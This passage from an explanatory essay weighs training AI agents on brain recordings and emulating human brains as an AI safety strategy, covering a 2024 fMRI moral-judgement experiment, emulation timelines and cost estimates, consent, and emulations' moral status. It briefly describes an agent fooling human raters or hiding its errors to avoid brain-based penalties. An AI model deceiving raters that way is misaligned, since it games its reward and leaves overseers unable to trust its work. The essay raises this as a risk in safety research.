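But the exact recovery in their equation requires a student with as many neurons as the teacher, and a cheaper agent has to be smaller. Qian and colleagues point out that a student with too few neurons can't form a chain long enough to hold the memory. It has to keep the running total in some other way, such as with a line attractor, even if it was trained on the activity of every neuron in the teacher. Compression also starts by removing the wiring that helped Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks, so there is less reason to expect a smaller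 student to work like the original.

That would be fine for some purposes. If the emulated person never has to remember a total for longer than ten seconds, both mechanisms give the same answers. After ten seconds, the chain loses the total while the line attractor keeps it. The two mechanisms also respond differently to damage. An engineer would have to decide which of these differences matter and test the student for them.

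Training could include interventions. For example, an engineer could save the activity of the emulation's visual regions while it looks at a red traffic light, then insert that activity while it looks at a green one. If the emulation brakes, the student should also brake when the engineer makes the same substitution in its visual module. A student that passes many such tests must use its modules roughly as the brain uses its regions, even if the modules work differently inside.

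Even so, no one could test everything. Silencing each of 86 billion neurons for one second would take 24 million hours of emulation and cost nearly a trillion dollars, without testing any pairs. Researchers would have to test groups of neurons instead. They could also calculate the effects of many small changes at once, as engineers do when they train ordinary networks. Spikes make this difficult because they are all or nothing, but a distilled student responds smoothly. Beniaguev has proposed using the single-neuron student this way to work out where to place synapses so that the neuron performs a chosen calculation.

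Full access to an emulation can't reveal where the emulation is wrong. If its builders chose the wrong rule for how synapses change, an agent that imitated the emulation perfectly would learn the same wrong rule, and the two would match in every comparison. Finding the mistake would require recordings from living brains.

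## Would agents trained on brains be safer, and is the work worth pursuing?

No experiment has yet shown that training on brain recordings gives an artificial agent better values. The most direct attempt failed, and the training didn't even make the language models more brain-like. There is a stronger case that a faithful emulation of a trustworthy person would be safe, but it would probably arrive after advanced AI, and the research needed to build it might make advanced AI arrive sooner.

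### Why sharing a brain's representations might help

Developers teach AI systems what people want largely through examples and ratings, but different rules can fit the same ratings. Suppose people prefer an assistant's honest answers, which also happen to sound confident. The assistant might learn to be honest or only to sound confident, and developers can't tell which from the ratings until the two conflict. If the raters' brains respond differently to honesty and confidence, training a network to match those responses could help it learn the difference. The earlier example of dogs and grass makes the same argument about pictures rather than values.

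Mineault and colleagues argue more broadly that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean and cooperate. Their paper divides technical safety into robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people mean and not just what they say) and assurance (being able to check that a system works as intended). It lists training on brain data as a way to improve the first two.

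So far, nearly all the evidence is about robustness. Training on brain data made some image networks harder to fool, which could make a driverless car safer, but an agent that sees as people do could still want different things.

Mineault and colleagues also accept that people are a flawed model, since people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They therefore propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. This is sensible but hard to do with brain recordings, because a scan of someone judging a stranger may contain prejudice as well as compassion, and a model trained to match the whole scan would learn both.

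A brain recording also can't correct the mistakes of the person it came from. If an AI system's answer fools the person rating it, their brain will presumably respond as if the answer were good. Using brain responses as rewards, as Donoso proposes, could even encourage deception. An agent that is penalized whenever someone's brain registers an error can avoid the penalty by hiding its errors as well as by not making them.

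### A test on moral judgement

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve language models with fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements. The recordings came from an earlier study in which volunteers read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. Karpov and colleagues trained four models, all with fewer than 900 million parameters, on these recordings, on questions from the ETHICS test of moral judgement, or on both. They ran the training 450 times with different settings.

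The table gives average results for the three larger models. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity in scans held back from training.

| Model | Accuracy after training on ETHICS only | Accuracy after training on ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before training | Brain score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
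| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The differences in accuracy mean little, because results varied greatly from run to run and some averages cover only three or four runs. The brain scores are more informative, but they barely changed, so the experiment never produced a more brain-like model to test for moral judgement. The models also predicted activity in brain regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in the visual regions included as a control. Karpov and colleagues concluded that the field needs more data on moral reasoning.

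Even a clear success on ETHICS would not have shown that a model acts ethically. The test measures whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong, and a model that recognises fraud may still commit it. A more useful experiment would give agents chances to cheat in situations unlike those in their training, and compare brain-trained agents with agents trained on shuffled scans or on the same volunteers' ratings.

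The word "alignment" can make the existing evidence sound more relevant to safety than it is. In neuroscience, "brain alignment" means that a model's activity predicts a brain's activity, while in AI safety, "alignment" means that a system has the goals its developers intended. The "misaligned" models that Merlin and Toneva trained had lost the ability to predict brain activity, particularly in language regions, but had not acquired bad goals.

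### Is a copy of a trusted person trustworthy?

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a two-day meeting that considered a more ambitious route to safety, emulating a whole human brain. An emulation might share human values because it is based directly on a human brain. If it preserves whatever causes a person's behaviour, anyone who trusts the person has a reason to trust the emulation.

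That trust doesn't carry over to a network trained on brain recordings. The network has learned what the person's brain did in the recorded situations, and an agent with real power would soon face others. Recordings also miss much of what drives people. Hunger, pain, fear and attachment depend on hormones and on small structures deep in the brain, where the most detailed recording methods work worst. Recording a loyal friend's cortex during a hundred films, for example, may reveal little about why the friend stays loyal.

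One reply is that an agent can learn the missing parts. Language models learned much about human motives from text alone, so imitation with some brain data might still be safer than training an agent purely by reward. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about average behaviour, and researchers would have to test it again in each new kind of situation. Emulation was supposed to reduce the need for such testing.

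Emulations could lose this advantage too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, points out that builders will be tempted to use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. Each part filled in this way weakens the reason to expect the emulation to have human values. It might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift as its artificial learning rules change it.

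An accurate emulation might not be safe either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, notes that antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep alter people's emotions or memory by changing brain chemistry slightly. Small errors in an emulation's chemistry could do the same, and its author warns that uploading might produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane". The emulated person would also face temptations nobody has faced before, such as copying themselves or increasing their intelligence. A reader of the forum post added that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and that enhanced emulations would create extreme inequality.

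### Does understanding have to come first?

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brains and AI safety, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that researchers probably won't be able to copy a brain without understanding it. The method would be to map the brain's wiring, measure how each type of neuron responds and run the result. Byrnes would like this to work, because a file that could run one person who is kind and clever, and do nothing else, would be very useful and hard to turn into something dangerous.

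One example is the neurons that release pulses of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes while an animal suckles its young. Their function takes one sentence to describe, but researchers needed decades to build a model that reproduced it from the properties of single cells. The neurons coordinate partly by releasing oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Another example is learning to avoid a food that causes nausea hours later. This seems to depend on chemical changes in neurons that last for three to eight hours, so an experimenter who watched for only a few seconds would miss them. A modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can't easily tell whether a mismatch between the model and the real brain matters, or what is causing it.

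The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, is more optimistic. He argues that evolution shaped brains to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears already work on this principle. His expectation is reasonable for fast electrical signals, but Byrnes's examples suggest that it is less reliable for slow chemical ones.

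If emulation requires understanding the brain first, that understanding will also help developers build brain-like AI. In an earlier post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes discusses a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a rhythm in crustaceans. Scientists have studied it for decades without fully explaining how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Similarly, AI developers need to know only what the brain's learning methods achieve, which is much easier than reproducing every cell involved. They could then build a version with ten times as much cortex and replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. Byrnes expects the world to have emulations without such AI for a couple of years at most.

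A participant in the Foresight workshop replied that researchers could skip most of the neuroscience. They would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved just like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. This is brain imitation learning. It avoids Byrnes's objection that researchers who understand the brain give everyone else the recipe. But the earlier objection still applies, because researchers who only imitate a brain can't be sure they have copied what made the person trustworthy.

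### Could the work speed up AI more than safety?

The forum post turns this worry into a general argument against emulation research. Some parts of a brain are much easier to model than others, so researchers will have working models of some parts long before they can emulate a whole person. For example, they might learn exactly how one type of neuron changes over several days. AI companies could combine such partial models with their own methods. A few might be enough to make an AI system more capable, but humane behaviour probably requires nearly all the parts. The post therefore argues that a completed emulation would be very valuable, but that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm.

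Working in secret might prevent this, but a project this large would need many specialists, and leaks would be hard to avoid. There are also companies that would want the results. The post mentions Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

In the replies, Byrnes mostly agrees about projects that aim for a complete emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. Thousands of studies already describe the cortex, which does most of the learning, so a complete map would add little that AI companies could use. It would add much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes locates innate drives such as compassion. These regions contain perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at this rate. A wiring map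 could show which groups to study first. AI companies don't need this knowledge to build powerful systems, so they are unlikely to produce it.

The post's author doubts that anyone can reliably identify the safe projects, because earlier safety research also accelerated AI and funders failed to foresee it. The author and Byrnes also disagree partly about strategy, since the author mainly wants to delay advanced AI, while Byrnes gives more weight to preparing for it.

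Another reader objected that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The post's author answered that emulations can matter only if brains have some important ability that AI still lacks, so a project close to success would have put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. This is a strong answer for a project that gets close, but it gives less reason to worry about the early stages. The author also accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far.

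The memo roughly estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's relevant research. Multiplying these gives a speed-up of 0.2 per cent, or less than a day for each year that advanced AI is away. An average like this can't rule out one big discovery. But the risk and the benefit of training on brain recordings both look small at present, because the gains have been modest and confined to small models.

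### Would emulations arrive in time to matter?

The Foresight report lists three conditions for using emulation as a safety strategy: advanced AI must not be too close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and that effort must not create other serious risks. Robert McIntyre, a speaker in 2023, thought that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years and that scanning one would cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has a complete wiring map of even a mouse brain.

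The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before anyone emulates a human brain. Even with superintelligent help, building an emulation would probably take at least a year after AGI. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, researchers would want to test the method on mice, and a human brain takes months to prepare and scan. The emulation would also be far more expensive to run than competing AI models. The author estimates that the chips needed for one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model.

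The author also doubts that an emulation would add much to what people already know about human values. Language models have learned about these values in detail from human writing, and researchers can interview living people, whereas the scan would destroy the brain. This argument is convincing if the aim is to find out what people value, but less so if the aim is to build an agent that acts on those values, because a system can describe kindness accurately without being kind. The author answers that developers can inspect and test an artificial system much more thoroughly than an emulated person, which is true, although their methods are still imperfect.

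The one scenario in which the memo sees real value is a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI that lasts long enough for somebody to build emulations. Earlier funding would then help only if the moratorium collapsed during the time it had saved. Suppose emulations take $T$ months to build, funding saves $\Delta$ months, and the moratorium has a chance $h$ of collapsing each month. The chance that the funding makes the difference is roughly

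$h\,\Delta\, e^{-hT}$

With $T = 12$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, which is the memo's guess for $100 million, this is at most 0.9 per cent. The author uses 0.3 per cent, since $h$ is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable value. Multiplying by a 1 per cent chance that such a moratorium happens and emulations prove useful, and by an assumed 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe, gives

$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.000003$

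or three chances in a million for $100 million. The memo presents this as a deliberately simplified calculation, and every input is a guess. Anyone who thinks a useful moratorium is ten times as likely should multiply the answer by ten. The first $10 million also looks about five times as cost-effective as the full $100 million.

One reply to the memo agreed that emulation would be a bad investment. The best opposing case came from a reader of the "net harmful" post, who argued that emulation would be the safest thing to fund once governments had banned AGI research. Ordinary scientists could check an emulated mouse against a real one, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system shares human values. The post's author replied that emulation research is a kind of AGI research, so it would undermine the ban. A comment on *Digital people could make AI safer* says the neuroscience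 might be useful long before emulation is, for instance through better brain-computer interfaces.

The memo's objections about timing and cost don't apply to training on recordings, which anyone with a public dataset can try now. Carefully repeating the moral judgement experiment with a larger model and more scans would cost very little compared with an emulation project and could show whether the basic idea has any promise.

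### Consent and privacy

Better experiments on values would need recordings of people making moral choices, which are more sensitive than recordings of people looking at photographs. Volunteers can decide what to say in a scanner but have much less control over what their brain activity reveals. They also can't easily foresee what later researchers will do with the data. The people whose scans Karpov and colleagues used had been paid and had given written consent for a study published in 2013, and could hardly have expected their scans to train language models a decade later. Deleting a scan doesn't remove what a network has already learned from it.

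Current decoding methods limit the privacy risk. The system that reconstructs typed sentences from MEG needed about ten hours of recordings from each cooperative volunteer, and a stranger would learn more from the same person's emails. But future decoders may extract more from old recordings, and people can't invalidate a stolen brain recording the way they can change a stolen password.

Data protection may not be enough, according to *Governing neuro-AI*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement to the European Commission. The expert group that issued it is concerned about whole systems of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that continuously collect brain data and use it to adapt to the user. Such a system could infer mental states that a person hasn't expressed, then influence those states and measure the result. The group acknowledges that many of these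 abilities are still unevenly developed, and asks for rules proportionate to both current and plausible future abilities.

This concern applies to agents that learn from brain-based rewards. A volunteer in an fMRI study gives data once, but a person whose brain supplies the reward is part of the training loop. The agent learns to do whatever changes that person's brain activity in the rewarded direction, and consent to recording doesn't obviously cover being influenced in this way.

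### What would researchers owe an emulated person?

An emulation might have interests that matter for their own sake. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that efforts to avoid creating AI systems that threaten humanity can increase the risk of mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. The simplest solution would be not to create such systems, but they think this may be unrealistic.

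The conflict is especially strong for emulations. The more an emulation works like the original person, the more trustworthy it is, and the harder it is to deny that it can suffer as that person could. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine* describes transferring consciousness to a machine as a subject of serious academic debate.

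The features that would make an emulation a good teacher are also the most troubling. Researchers could restart it from the same moment as often as they liked, put it in danger to see what it does, or silence its neurons one by one. Silencing each neuron for one second would take more than 4,000 years of the emulation's waking life. If its brain chemistry were simulated incorrectly, it might also be in constant distress without being able to show it.

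Consent from the original person would help but might not be enough, because the emulation would live through the experiments and might change its mind. At a minimum, researchers could ask the emulation for consent and let it stop. This would complicate a training method that relies on rewinding, because an emulation restored to an earlier state would not remember refusing, so the researchers would have to keep a record of its refusal.

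Some uses don't require emulating a whole person. An emulated visual cortex might be enough to train a network to recognise pedestrians in fog, and there is much less reason to think that a visual cortex by itself could suffer. But it would be no use for teaching an agent human values, which seems to require the most complete emulation.
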